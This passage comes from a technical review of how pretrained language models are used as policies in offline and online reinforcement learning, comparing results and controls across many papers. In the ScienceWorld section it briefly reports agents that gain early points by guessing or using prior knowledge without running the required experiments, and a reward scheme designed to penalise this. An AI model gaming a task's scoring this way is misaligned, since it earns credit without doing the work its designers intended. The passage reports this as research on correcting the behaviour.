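Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this recipe left much of the language model's value unused. Their own system, LaMo (Language Models for Motion Control), has four parts:

- GPT-2's published weights fill the inner layers of a Decision Transformer.
- These weights stay frozen. LoRA trains small corrections to the attention matrices, which control how much each token draws on the earlier ones. The trainable part is 0.7% of the transformer.
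- Small non-linear networks replace the linear layers that convert numbers into vectors and vectors into actions.
- The network continues to predict Wikipedia text while it learns from the recordings, using its original word layers for that task. The loss is L_action + λL_language, with λ set to 0, 0.1 or 1.

The second and fourth parts are two of several ways to protect what a network learned in pretraining. The third part addresses the mismatch between words and joint angles that L_cos was meant to fix, but it leaves the new layers freer to learn a suitable translation.

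LaMo did best where rewards or recordings were scarce. In Kitchen, a simulated robot arm must complete several chores, such as opening a microwave, and gets a reward only when it finishes one. The table gives scores on the usual scale, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Share of recordings used | LaMo | Decision Transformer | Method of Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, complete set | 100% | 64.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 |
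| Kitchen, partial set | 100% | 46.6 | 33.8 | 20.4 |
| Kitchen, partial set | 1% | 11.6 | 0.9 | 9.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.5% | 57.0 | 35.8 | 49.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 0.5% | 66.9 | 16.7 | 46.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 100% | 73.3 | 70.2 | 67.4 |

LaMo scored four times as high as the Decision Transformer on Walker2d when both were trained on very few recordings, a gap far larger than the variation between seeds. The gap nearly vanished when they were trained on all the recordings. Raffel and colleagues saw the same pattern with T5. Other comparisons are very uncertain with only three seeds. On the Atari game Breakout, for example, LaMo scored 473 and the Decision Transformer 403, with standard deviations of 196 and 148.

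The earlier Wikipedia recipe did badly on full datasets in this comparison. On Kitchen, it scored less than half as much as a Decision Transformer with no pretraining. On Breakout, it scored 129, although Reid and colleagues had reported a small improvement there with less data. The same kind of starting weights can therefore help or harm, depending on the rest of the training.

The ordinary Decision Transformer lacks all four parts of LaMo, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the pretrained weights. In separate tests, Shi and colleagues found that LaMo performed worse with linear input layers, with all weights trained, or with the transformer frozen and no LoRA. The language loss prevented a late decline in performance on Kitchen, but elsewhere it mainly preserved the ability to predict text. On locomotion tasks with plenty of data and frequent rewards, LaMo scored below established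 value-based methods. The best of them scored 84.0 on Walker2d and 48.3 on HalfCheetah, where LaMo scored 42.5.

### Where the gain appears

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, looked inside the networks that Reid and colleagues had used. The study also supplies the random-initialisation control missing from their work, since it trained GPT-2's architecture from both pretrained and random weights with the same code. On the medium recordings, the scores were:

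| Robot | Random weights | GPT-2 weights | ImageGPT weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67.7 | 79.5 | 2.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 48.6 | 48.4 | 1.3 |
| Walker2d | 71.0 | 71.2 | 4.3 |

Language pretraining raised Hopper's score by about 12 points and made no difference for the other two robots. A general skill for handling sequences should help all three, since their recordings have the same form.

The collapse with image weights seems to be at least partly due to gradient clipping. To prevent oversized updates, the training code shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds 0.25. With ImageGPT's weights, the gradients were so large that most ended up near this limit, and one normalisation layer near the input accounted for most of their length. Clipping therefore left very small updates for the rest of the network. LaMo provides some support for this explanation, because ImageGPT's weights did much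 less damage there, where the pretrained layers were frozen. Across six Atari tests, LaMo with ImageGPT's weights averaged 113.6, close to the plain Decision Transformer's 117.7, although it failed almost completely on Pong with a tenth of the data. The full LaMo averaged 165.6. Image pretraining brought no benefit, but the score of 3.7 exaggerates the difference between image and language pretraining.

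Takagi also compared the networks before and after they learned from the recordings. GPT-2's weights had changed only a little, but its activity had changed a lot. This is possible because a small change in the early layers affects every layer after them. According to a statistical estimate, the activity in the pretrained network carried less information about the inputs and the correct actions than the activity in the randomly initialised one. The pretrained network's better score on Hopper therefore probably didn't come from extracting more information from the recordings. Takagi suggested that the nearly unchanged weights might hold useful knowledge from pretraining.

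Another experiment gave the network only the current time step, without any history. The network with GPT-2's weights still learned efficiently, and replacing a single block of a random network with a pretrained one could be enough to produce this result. Takagi interprets this to mean that language pretraining supplies something that can stand in for context. But if the benefit remains when there is hardly any sequence to process, it may not depend on skill with sequences, and easier optimisation would explain the result just as well.

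### Pretraining on random sequences

Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-Training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested that possibility by replacing Wikipedia with meaningless sequences. They used a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. For each of the chain's 100 states, a program draws 100 random numbers and converts them into the probabilities of moving to each state. It then generates a long sequence from these fixed probabilities, and the transformer learns to predict the next state.

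The sequence has no grammar, no long-range structure and no connection with robots. The network trained on it for 20,000 updates, a quarter of the number used for Wikipedia, and then learned from the D4RL recordings as usual. The tests added Ant, a four-legged robot, which brought the total to 12 datasets, with 20 seeds for each.

| Pretraining | Average over 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
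| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Random tokens, each independent of the others | 71.3 |
| Markov chain | 73.6 |

Pretraining on Wikipedia helped, but pretraining on Markov-chain data helped more than twice as much. This evidence is much stronger than that from the earlier studies because it comes from more runs. A rough calculation from the published spreads gives a standard error of about 0.4 points for each average, so the gaps between Wikipedia, the Markov chain and no pretraining are unlikely to be due to chance. Hopper again accounted for about half of the Markov chain's advantage over no pretraining, while scores on the medium datasets barely changed for any robot.

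The result for independent tokens is the most informative. No token in such a sequence helps predict another, so the network can't learn to copy an earlier token or track a pattern. At best, it can learn to give all 100 tokens equal probability. Yet this pretraining did at least as well as pretraining on Wikipedia. More structure didn't help. The average fell to 73.0 with chains in which each state depended on the previous two, and to 71.8 when each depended on the previous five. Even 1,000 updates on the simple chain, barely enough to learn anything, raised the average to 70.5.

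Wang and colleagues then tried the idea on CQL, which uses a small ordinary network instead of a transformer. They generated a random environment, assigned each state and action a random vector of the right length, and trained the network to predict the next state. This took about five minutes on one graphics processor. CQL's average score rose from 78.0 to 84.9, or to 83.7 when the generated states were independent of each other. Sequence skills can't explain the improvement, because CQL's network handles one state and one action at a time.

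They doubted that any useful features had transferred and suspected that pretraining had made the later optimisation smoother. This remains a conjecture, since the experiments don't identify what changed in the weights. The experiments do show that the gain doesn't require the meaning or long-range structure of text. Some of the gain that Reid and colleagues reported also seems to depend on how it is measured. On Hopper's medium recordings, they found an improvement of 14.5 points with ChibiT, whereas Wang and colleagues found 0.2 with the same kind of small Wikipedia model. Wang and colleagues used scores from the end of training, while Reid and colleagues used the best score reached during training. Finding that best score requires testing the agent in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

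### Shuffled text

Shi and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from an experiment with LaMo that a model with better language ability is a better starting point for control. They trained two more networks with GPT-2's architecture, one on ordinary Wikipedia text and the other on the same text in random order. Starting from either network, LaMo was competitive with the Decision Transformer, but on some tasks it did worse than with GPT-2's published weights.

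This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. The network trained on intact Wikipedia text also did worse than GPT-2, so scrambled word order can't be the only reason the network trained on shuffled text did worse. GPT-2 was trained on about ten billion tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as the Wikipedia corpus contains. Longer training on more varied data might improve the weights for reasons unrelated to language. To show that word order matters, the network trained on intact text would have to clearly outperform the one trained on shuffled text, over more than three seeds.

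The two studies may both be right, because they use pretrained weights in different ways. In the Markov-chain experiments, all the weights of a small network could change, and the full set of recordings was available. The starting weights affect how easily such a network trains, but training can replace any feature that isn't useful. LaMo freezes a much larger network and learns from as little as 0.5% of the recordings. It has to build its policy from existing features, so their quality should matter more. Testing a GPT-2-sized Markov-chain model inside LaMo, on Kitchen and the smallest locomotion datasets, would distinguish between the two explanations.

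Pretraining on synthetic data takes little compute and is therefore a strong alternative to language-model weights when all the weights can be trained. There is a better case for language-model weights when the backbone is frozen and data are scarce, but the experiments supporting it are weaker.

### A billion-parameter backbone

More recent work uses larger models and tasks that come with a written description. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTA-DT, which learns from recordings of many related tasks and then attempts new ones. Its observations and actions are still numbers, but each task has a short description, such as "rotate faucet clockwise".

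A small recurrent network compresses the latest steps of an episode into 64 numbers that identify the task. Training matches these numbers to an encoding of the task's description. For a new task, the agent searches for the 64 numbers that best fit the description and starts acting on them. After 20 steps, it begins to update them from what has happened so far. One frozen copy of Llama 3.2, a language model with about a billion parameters, encodes the description, predicts the next state, the reward and the return-to-go, and chooses the actions. It uses the same LoRA correction for all of these tasks.

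The main test was Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent learned from 18 tasks and then tried four new ones for which it had no recordings. Zhao and colleagues ran several versions to find out whether the pretrained backbone was necessary.

| Network that chooses the actions | Source of text encoding | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, pretrained and frozen, with LoRA | The same network | 1292.5 |
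| Decision Transformer, 0.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | Separate pretrained encoder | 1218.2 |
| GPT-2 small, pretrained and frozen, with LoRA | The same network | 1186.7 |
| Llama 3.2 architecture, random and frozen, with LoRA | The same random network | 916.8 |

The separate encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match captions with images. With this encoder, a tiny network trained from scratch came within 6% of the full system's score and did about as well as the version built on GPT-2. The tiny network also beat the strongest earlier method, which scored 1103.5. On Ant-Dir, where a four-legged robot must run in a given direction, the tiny network scored 957 and the full system 981.

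The last row of the table is a weak control, although it seems to show a huge benefit from pretraining. Unlike in an ordinary random-initialisation control, a billion random weights stay fixed, and training can adjust only 0.85 million LoRA parameters and some small attached layers. A low-rank correction may be enough for weights that are already nearly suitable, which random weights are not.

The same change also ruins the text encoding. A random network has not learned to give similar descriptions similar vectors, so the agent can infer very little from a new task's description about which familiar tasks it resembles. When the researchers kept the pretrained Llama but stopped matching task numbers to descriptions, the return fell to 868.0, slightly below the random backbone's. Much of the random version's deficit could therefore arise because it cannot use the description, although an irrelevant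 remark in a description can also mislead the full system.

The comparison with the small network is more useful, and it suggests a pretrained text encoder contributes more to the success than a pretrained decision network. The remaining gap of 74 points is about twice the variation between seeds. But the two systems differ greatly in size as well as in pretraining, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. A fairer control would combine CLIP's encoder with a larger network trained in full from random weights.

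### Generating extra recordings

In *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (LaMA-DT; Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same team also uses the language-model backbone to generate additional recordings, then trains it on them as the policy.

The model first trains on six tasks using the real recordings. In four of them, it learns to predict the next state, fill in the missing middle of an episode, continue an episode from its first step, and reconstruct an episode backwards from its last state. In the other two, it learns to describe an episode in words and to generate an episode from a description. Each task has its own LoRA adapter, and all six also train a shared adapter, which later serves as the starting point for the policy.

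The model then generates several continuations from the first step of a real episode. Each of the six trained versions scores the probability of each generated episode, and the program keeps the episodes with the highest average log-probability. A label marks every episode as real or generated, so the policy can learn from both without treating them as equivalent. When the policy acts, the label is always set to "real".

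On 30 Meta-World tasks with near-optimal recordings, LaMA-DT succeeded in 38.4% of attempts with 1% of the data and 61.5% with 10%. HarmoDT, the strongest earlier Decision Transformer, succeeded in 22.4% and 46.8%. These averages come from three seeds. With a full set of mixed-quality recordings, LaMA-DT's lead shrank to 6.4 percentage points (69.8% against 63.4%), and the lead disappeared when LaMA-DT kept generated episodes without filtering them.

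Filtering also made the generated episodes more accurate, cutting the average squared error in their physics by about two-thirds on a running task. Adding too many generated episodes can still hurt performance, presumably because small errors build up over an episode and draw the policy towards situations that don't occur. With scarce data, performance tended to level off or fall once there were 1.5 generated episodes for every real one. With plentiful data, the best ratio was about one generated episode to two real ones.

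It's unclear how much of this benefit depends on knowledge from text. The model's original corpus probably contains little about the numerical dynamics of a particular robot arm, so the generator has to learn them from the same few recordings as the policy. The descriptions could help it apply what it learns from one task to others with similar goals. The main ablations remove exercises, the filter or the shared LoRA correction, but all keep the pretrained backbone. A randomly initialized network trained on the same six exercises might recover part of the benefit, as the Markov-chain results suggest.

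### Language-model weights in recommendation

Researchers have also applied LaMo's method to recommender systems, where the agent's actions are the items it shows a user and the rewards are clicks or ratings. *Maximum In-Support Return Modeling for Dynamic Recommendation with Language Model Prior* (Chen, Wang and Yao, 2025) presents MDT4Rec, a system built from GPT-2 weights, LoRA, non-linear input layers and an extra language loss.

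MDT4Rec addresses a known weakness of the Decision Transformer. If one recorded user had a poor start and another had a good finish, the Decision Transformer tends to continue each history as it originally went and struggles to combine the two. MDT4Rec estimates the best return it could achieve with different lengths of history and keeps the length with the highest estimate, which lets it ignore a run of bad recommendations.

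MDT4Rec had the highest total reward on all five datasets and in an online shopping simulator, but the language-model weights contributed little. Without them, the total reward fell from 89.9 to 88.8 on Coat (product ratings), from 38.6 to 37.6 on MovieLens (films) and from 33.0 to 32.0 on KuaiRec (videos). Each drop was much smaller than the reported spread, which was about 22 on Coat.

Larger language models made no consistent difference either. On Coat, GPT-2 Large scored 89.9 and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 90.5. The gap was wider on the music dataset YahooR3, where GPT-2 scored 83.2 and Qwen 93.6, but GPT-2 did slightly better in the shopping simulator. Chen and colleagues credit the pretrained weights with better generalisation, but their results are stronger evidence for the new input layers. Replacing these non-linear layers with linear ones reduced the reward in the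 simulator by about 6.5%, whereas removing the language-model weights lowered performance on the three datasets by between 1% and 3%.

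## Language models trained from recorded demonstrations

Language models are usually trained on recorded demonstrations by behaviour cloning, which teaches them to imitate the recorded actions. If the demonstrations are written as text instead of numbers, a model can keep its pretrained input and output layers, and what it already learned about objects such as keys and doors may affect its actions.

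### From text to action

*Self-Supervised Behavior Cloned Transformers are Path Crawlers for Text Games* (Wang and Jansen, 2023) uses a typical format. The input is a single string containing the task, the previous observation, the last action and the current observation, and a T5 model learns to output the demonstrator's next action. For example, the input might be "Task: open the red door. Before: a red key 2 steps forward. Last action: go forward. Now: a red key 1 step forward", and the correct output would be "pick up".

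Training raises the probability of the recorded action a, given the input text s:

L = −Σ log π(a|s), where log π(a|s) = Σ log p(wᵢ | s, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the action. This is ordinary language-model training in which only the action's tokens count toward the loss, so the model needs no new layers. To act, the model generates a ranked list of candidate actions, and the program carries out the first one that the game accepts.

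During training, every input comes from the demonstrator's episodes. Once the agent acts for itself, its inputs depend on its own earlier actions. If it turns away from the red key at the wrong moment, it may face a wall that the demonstrator never did, and no recording shows how to turn back. Its next action is closer to a guess, and a second mistake takes it further from the recordings. This is the distributional shift that Levine and colleagues described for offline learning in general.

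Small error rates add up over long tasks. If its errors were independent, an agent that picks the right action 98% of the time would complete 50 steps without a mistake in only 36% of episodes. Many mistakes are harmless, but some can't be undone.

### ScienceWorld

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models that answer science questions well can also carry out the experiments. The benchmark is a text simulation of ten connected places, including a kitchen, a workshop and a greenhouse, with 30 types of task from the elementary-school curriculum. In one task, the agent has to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It must find the fork, carry it to the workshop, wire it into a circuit with a battery and a bulb, check whether the bulb lights up, and put the fork in the correct answer box. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for intermediate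 steps. The 25 kinds of action and roughly 200 types of object allow about 200,000 commands at each step, very few of which make sense.

The largest agents were T5 models with 11 billion parameters. They started from the weights of Macaw, a T5 trained to answer science questions, and learned from episodes that hand-written programs had solved. One version used plain behavior cloning, while the other was a text Decision Transformer, which also took the sum of future rewards as input. The main baseline was a DRRN, the small value-learning network for text games, which had no pretraining and learned by interacting with the simulator. An appendix reports results for smaller T5 models.

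| Agent | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DRRN, trained by interaction | 1.5 million | 0.17 |
| Macaw, cloned | 11 billion | 0.08 |
| Macaw, text Decision Transformer | 11 billion | 0.08 |
| Macaw, cloned | 770 million | 0.17 |
| Plain T5, cloned | 770 million | 0.15 |
| Macaw, text Decision Transformer | 770 million | 0.15 |
| Plain T5, text Decision Transformer | 770 million | 0.13 |

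The DRRN scored 0.17, which is twice the score of networks more than 7,000 times its size but still a poor result. Choosing at random among valid commands averaged about 0.03. On the task of finding a non-living thing, random choice scored 0.63, more than any trained agent.

The amount of training is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract mentions "millions of expert demonstrations", but the paper lists 211,092 single-step training examples for cloning and 224,902 for the Decision Transformer. Spread over about 3,600 training variations of the tasks, the cloning examples would amount to roughly one 59-step demonstration per variation. The main text gives a million weight updates for both the T5 models and the DRRN, but the appendix gives 100,000 for T5. The DRRN took 100,000 steps in each of eight parallel copies of the environment, or 800,000 in total. The listed computing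 times suggest that it was also trained separately on each of the 30 tasks, while a single T5 had to learn them all.

Wang and colleagues attribute the language-model agents' low scores to how few of their generated commands were valid. At first, the T5 agents produced so many invalid or useless commands that they scored zero. The researchers then had T5 generate 16 candidates at each step and ran the highest-ranked one that was on the simulator's list of valid commands.

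Both the DRRN and the T5 agents used the list of valid commands, but it probably helped the DRRN more. The DRRN scores every command on the list, so it always considers the right one. T5 can choose the right command only if it is among the 16 it generated. The DRRN also had the list throughout training, so it didn't have to explore thousands of meaningless commands. A fairer test would have T5 rank all the valid commands by probability, as Carta and colleagues did with their six actions, though this would be slow with 11 billion parameters and a long list.

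To check directly for knowledge from pretraining, the benchmark pairs some tasks involving a familiar object with versions involving an invented object whose properties are random. An agent could use the knowledge that metal conducts electricity to skip the experiment with a fork, but it would have to test "unknown substance B". The cloned 11-billion-parameter model scored 0.05 on the familiar version and 0.04 on the other. On the genetics tasks, it scored lower with pea plants (0.06) than with an invented plant (0.13). According to Wang and colleagues, the agents struggled so much with basics such as navigation that they never reached the point where they could use their scientific knowledge.

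The cloned Macaw model with 770 million parameters matched the DRRN, which weakens the case against imitation. Wang and colleagues warn that badly chosen training settings might explain the larger model's failure. Carta and colleagues later cited the benchmark to support the view that agents need direct interaction, but the smaller model's tie with the DRRN makes that view hard to support from these results. Training on science questions raised the smaller models' scores by about 0.02. None of the T5 agents started from random weights, so the results don't show what general pretraining contributed.

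### Better inputs and better demonstrations

*SwiftSage* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports much better results from Swift, a cloned model with 770 million parameters. Swift's input includes the last ten actions with their results and rewards, as well as the rooms it has visited, whereas the earlier agents' input went back only one step. Its training set also contains fewer examples of the most common tasks and actions. On a scale of 0 to 100, Swift averaged 49.2, compared with 14.7 for the 11-billion-parameter Decision Transformer and 15.6 for the DRRN. The longer history is a plausible reason for the gain, since an agent with one step of history has no record that it searched the kitchen six moves ago. The more balanced data and the instruction-tuned starting weights may also have contributed.

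Swift struggles to recover from mistakes, as is typical of cloning, because its demonstrations contain only the shortest correct solutions. When a stove is broken, for example, Swift tends to repeat commands that have no effect. Lin and colleagues' full system, SwiftSage, calls GPT-4 when Swift goes five steps without a reward, proposes an invalid command, is about to make a critical decision such as giving the final answer, or encounters something unexpected. GPT-4 then makes a plan and turns it into a short list of commands.

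SwiftSage, which combines a cloned model with GPT-4, scored 84.7. GPT-4 alone scored 36.4 with ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning between actions. The cloned model seems to add familiarity with the simulator, which GPT-4 lacked, while GPT-4 adds the ability to recover from mistakes. Comparisons with the 2022 scores are rough because GPT-4 could teleport to any room, which the original benchmark allows only in a simplified mode.

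On simpler games, learning from demonstrations worked better than learning by interaction. Wang and Jansen used behavior cloning to train a T5 with 220 million parameters on three games that involve arithmetic, sorting objects and tidying a house. It achieved an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.26 for a DRRN, which learned by interaction, and 0.57 for GPT-4 without further training.

They also showed that a winning episode can be a poor demonstration. In the arithmetic game, a player might pick up the right object by luck without reading the problem, and an agent that copies this will fail in the next game. Their program searched for winning episodes, grouped them by action sequence, and kept the groups from which a small T5 learned to win unseen games. The cloned agent then scored 0.64, about 90% of the score with purpose-made demonstrations. Selecting episodes this way improved performance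 by 15% to 43% over choosing winning episodes at random.

### ScienceWorld scores since 2025

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines cloning with offline reinforcement learning. Its agent, built on the language model Mistral-7B, divides a task into subtasks and keeps a short written summary of its progress instead of the full history. The agent first clones expert episodes, then plays the game itself. Adding its own episodes to the expert ones extends the dataset to situations that its mistakes lead to.

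The second round of training estimates values from this dataset and copies each action with a weight:

weight = exp(A/β), where A = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action gets a weight above 1 if its estimated value is higher than the baseline for its situation, and below 1 if it is lower. The constant β controls how sharply the weights differ. The agent can therefore learn from flawed episodes while copying their mistakes less strongly than their successes.

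The agent scored 80.3 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and 75.2 on unseen ones. The strongest earlier method with the same language model scored 67.3 and 65.1, and GPT-4 with ReAct scored 44.3 and 38.1. Zhen and colleagues report that cloning alone beat the earlier methods. Some of the gain therefore comes from the compact input and the subtask labels, which another language model added to the expert episodes.

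General-purpose models had reached similar scores by 2025 without training on demonstrations from the benchmark. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave them a three-sentence prompt and up to 100 steps per game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 82.3 on ScienceWorld, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 averaged 80.1. Cui and colleagues think the training data of many such models probably included material from the games. Early mistakes can also derail these agents. In one example, an agent fails to pick up a piece of lead, doesn't notice, and later tries to use it.

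These scores can't be combined into a single ranking because researchers run the benchmark differently. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) leaves some rival methods out of its comparison for this reason. *State2State* (2026) gives a reward only for a perfect score and reports the share of tasks completed, which can be much lower than an average score that includes partial credit. Some agents still get help with valid commands. In *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), for example, the prompt lists every action possible at that moment.

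Prior knowledge made no visible difference in 2022, but agents have since used it to avoid doing the experiments. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) describes agents that collect early points by guessing or using what they already know, and then stop making progress. Its training procedure halves the reward when the score stalls in this way. It multiplies the reward by 0.25 if an agent earns at least half the points on a task that requires an experiment but performs no experimental action.

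### What pretraining adds to an imitator

Li, Puig and colleagues (2022) ran the random-initialisation control that was missing from ScienceWorld in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*. They used VirtualHome, a simulated home in which an agent carries out tasks such as putting two apples in the fridge. GPT-2 received the goal, the earlier actions and the visible objects, mostly as text, and new output layers chose a verb and an object. The agent learned from 20,000 episodes produced by a planning program with access to hidden information about the home.

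The hardest test used goals that combined familiar items in new ways. For instance, plates and fridges both appeared in training goals, but no training goal involved putting a plate in a fridge. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Version of the agent | Familiar kinds of task | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights, all trained further | 87.6 | 58.2 |
| Random initial weights | 90.8 | 47.0 |
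| Pretrained weights, frozen | 51.2 | 17.0 |
| Pretrained weights, each part of the input averaged into one vector | 74.0 | 2.0 |

Pretraining didn't help with familiar kinds of task, but it added 11 points on new combinations. The paper's headline improvement of 43.6% is larger because it compares the agent with networks of a different design. The poor result with frozen weights agrees with Yin and colleagues, who also trained on fixed targets and found that BERT's weights needed to be updated during training.

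Li and colleagues tested whether the gain depended on the meaning of words. One version shuffled GPT-2's vocabulary, so that a goal about a fork and a table became something like "brought wise character trees fine yet". Another replaced words with numbers and trained a new input layer for them. When trained on 500 demonstrations, the agent completed 22.2% of the new combinations with ordinary text, 18.6% with shuffled words and 18.0% with numbers. With 20,000 demonstrations, the results were 58.2%, 58.8% and 57.8%, in the same order.

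Even with shuffled words, the pretrained network did much better than the randomly initialised one did with ordinary text. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from being prepared to process sequences in general, as in the experiments with Markov chains, rather than from knowledge of household objects. Ordinary text may reduce the number of demonstrations an agent needs, but its advantage was uneven, and with 1,000 demonstrations shuffled words did equally well.

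The test favoured meaningless codes because every object and relation in the new goals had appeared in training, so the agent had a chance to learn what to do with each code. New objects would be harder. Gruppi and colleagues found that random codes failed on unfamiliar household items, but ALBERT's vectors did not.

In BabyAI, Li and colleagues compared an agent given text descriptions with one given features that a small image-processing network extracted from the grid. When trained on 500 demonstrations of putting one object next to another, the agent with text succeeded in 93.0% of episodes and the agent with grid features in 53.6%. With 10,000 demonstrations, both succeeded in more than 99%.

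The agent can also learn without a demonstrator. It attempts tasks with a mixture of random actions and its own choices, and a program relabels useful failures as demonstrations of what the agent did. For example, if the agent was supposed to put an apple in the fridge but left it on the kitchen table, the episode becomes a demonstration of putting an apple on the table. The agent is trained to imitate these episodes and then tries again. On a separate set of VirtualHome tasks, it completed 46.7% of familiar kinds of task and 25.5% of new combinations. PPO with the same network design completed none, but when it started from the weights learned in this way, it reached 53.7% and 27.8%. The relabelling rules are specific to VirtualHome, so another environment would need its own.

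### Imitation compared with interaction

*Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents* (Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues, 2021) compared a T5 model trained by behavioral cloning with a reinforcement-learning agent that plans ahead. Both repeatedly refined a query to a keyword search engine to find Wikipedia passages that answer a question. A refinement could add a word, change a word's weight, or require or exclude a word.

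No recordings of expert searches were available, so the researchers generated them. At each step, a program with access to the answer tried many refinements and kept the one that improved the results most. With every kind of refinement allowed, this produced 298,654 steps from 77,492 questions. The researchers then trained T5, with 11 billion parameters, to copy the steps without access to the answers. The other agent was based on MuZero, an algorithm that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and searches through possible sequences before acting. It trained for 1.6 million steps, with the improvement in search results as its reward.

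| Method | Ranking quality of top five passages (0–100) | Answer in first passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine alone | 21.5 | 28.7 |
| Search engine, results reordered by BERT | 24.8 | 44.9 |
| MuZero agent | 32.2 | 48.0 |
| Best cloned T5 | 44.3 | 52.6 |

T5 clearly did better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. T5 had 100 times as many parameters as MuZero's language model and was trained on more text. Its demonstrations also came from a program that had access to the answers, whereas MuZero received only occasional hints early in training. MuZero ended up using a single tactic, doubling the weight of a word.

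A T5 search agent with the full range of refinements never recovered from an early error on a question about the last basketball player to enter the NBA draft "out of highschool". It required the misspelled word "highschool" to appear in every result, which removed the useful pages because they spell it as two words. Another T5 agent could only change the weights of words, so it couldn't exclude a page by mistake. It found good results within three steps and was also the best T5 agent overall. Adolphs and colleagues question how well a model can generalise if it trains offline, "never being exposed to its own predictions".

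Carta and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training three copies of the same Flan-T5 to walk to a named object. One copy learned online with PPO for 400,000 steps. The other two learned by behavioural cloning from 400,000 recorded transitions each, one from a hand-written bot that always succeeds and the other from the agent that had learned online. Carta and colleagues then tested all three with ordinary words and with invented names for the objects and colours.

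| Training | Success, ordinary words | Success, invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Cloning the perfect bot | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Cloning the online-trained agent | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The last row is the most informative because the clone had the same network as its teacher and could in principle have matched it exactly, yet it scored 13 points lower. We would expect this if small copying errors led the clone into situations that the recordings didn't cover. The clones' 99% confidence intervals extend seven or eight points in each direction, so the difference between the two clones with ordinary words could be due to chance. Carta and colleagues also conclude that online learning copes better with invented words than cloning the bot does, but success fell by 8 points with online learning and 10 with cloning, and that difference is too small to support their conclusion.

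Both clones did surprisingly badly for such a simple task. Li and colleagues' GPT-2 agent, also trained by cloning, succeeded in 97.9% of episodes on a very similar BabyAI task after only 500 demonstrations. Its input described all 49 squares in view instead of listing the visible objects, and it chose actions through a new output layer. These differences, or the training settings, may explain much of the gap. In this experiment, Flan-T5 did better with 400,000 steps of online practice than with 400,000 steps of imitation, but imitation could probably exceed a success rate of 0.73.

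## The language model as the policy, trained by trial and error

A language model can also learn from rewards by playing the game itself. Playing gives it practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which cloned agents lack, but learning again depends on reaching a first success. Pretraining could help by making sensible attempts more likely from the start.

Carta and colleagues tested this idea with GLAM (Grounded Language Models). They used it to train, online, the Flan-T5 agent that outperformed its cloned copies.

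### How GLAM chooses an action

At every step of the game, GLAM does the following:

1. A program writes a prompt. It lists the six possible actions, states the goal (such as "open the red door"), and gives the last three observations and the two actions taken between them. It ends with a label for the next action, which is still blank.
2. For each possible action a, the model computes the probability of each token w₁, w₂ and so on, given the prompt p and the action's earlier tokens. The product of these is the action's score: P(a|p) = P(w₁|p) × P(w₂|p, w₁) × …
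3. The program divides each score by the sum of all six, so that they add up to one.
4. It draws an action at random from this distribution and carries it out.

The third step is necessary because a language model gives most of its probability to text that isn't an action. Suppose "go forward" has a probability of 0.03, "turn left" has 0.01, and the other four actions have 0.01 in total. The agent will then go forward 60% of the time, even though the model gave those words only a 3% chance of continuing the prompt.

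In practice, the program adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, and converts the sums with a softmax function. The formula printed in the GLAM paper has an error here. Its numerator uses the exponential of the log-probability, but its denominator adds up exponentials of the plain probabilities, so the results wouldn't sum to one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, give the correct form for a similar method:

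π(a|p) = exp(log P(a|p)) / Σ exp(log P(a′|p)) = P(a|p) / Σ P(a′|p)

The sum runs over all the allowed actions a′. The exponential cancels the logarithm, so this is the same division as in step 3.

### The PPO update

PPO needs an estimate of the value function. GLAM gets this from a value head, a small network with three hidden layers, attached to the decoder in place of the layer that outputs words.

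The algorithm alternates between playing and learning. In each round, 32 copies of the game run for 40 steps each, which produces 1,280 transitions. For each transition, PPO estimates the advantage, A. This is roughly the discounted return that followed the action minus the return that the value head predicted, so a positive advantage means that the action turned out better than expected. PPO then changes the weights to increase the average of this quantity:

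min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), where ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the agent took it. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit, and GLAM sets ε to 0.2. If the agent picked up the red key when that action had a probability of 0.10, and the advantage was positive, raising the probability improves PPO's objective only up to 0.12. If the advantage was negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. Updates for other transitions can still push the probability past these limits, but clipping discourages large changes in response to a single lucky episode.

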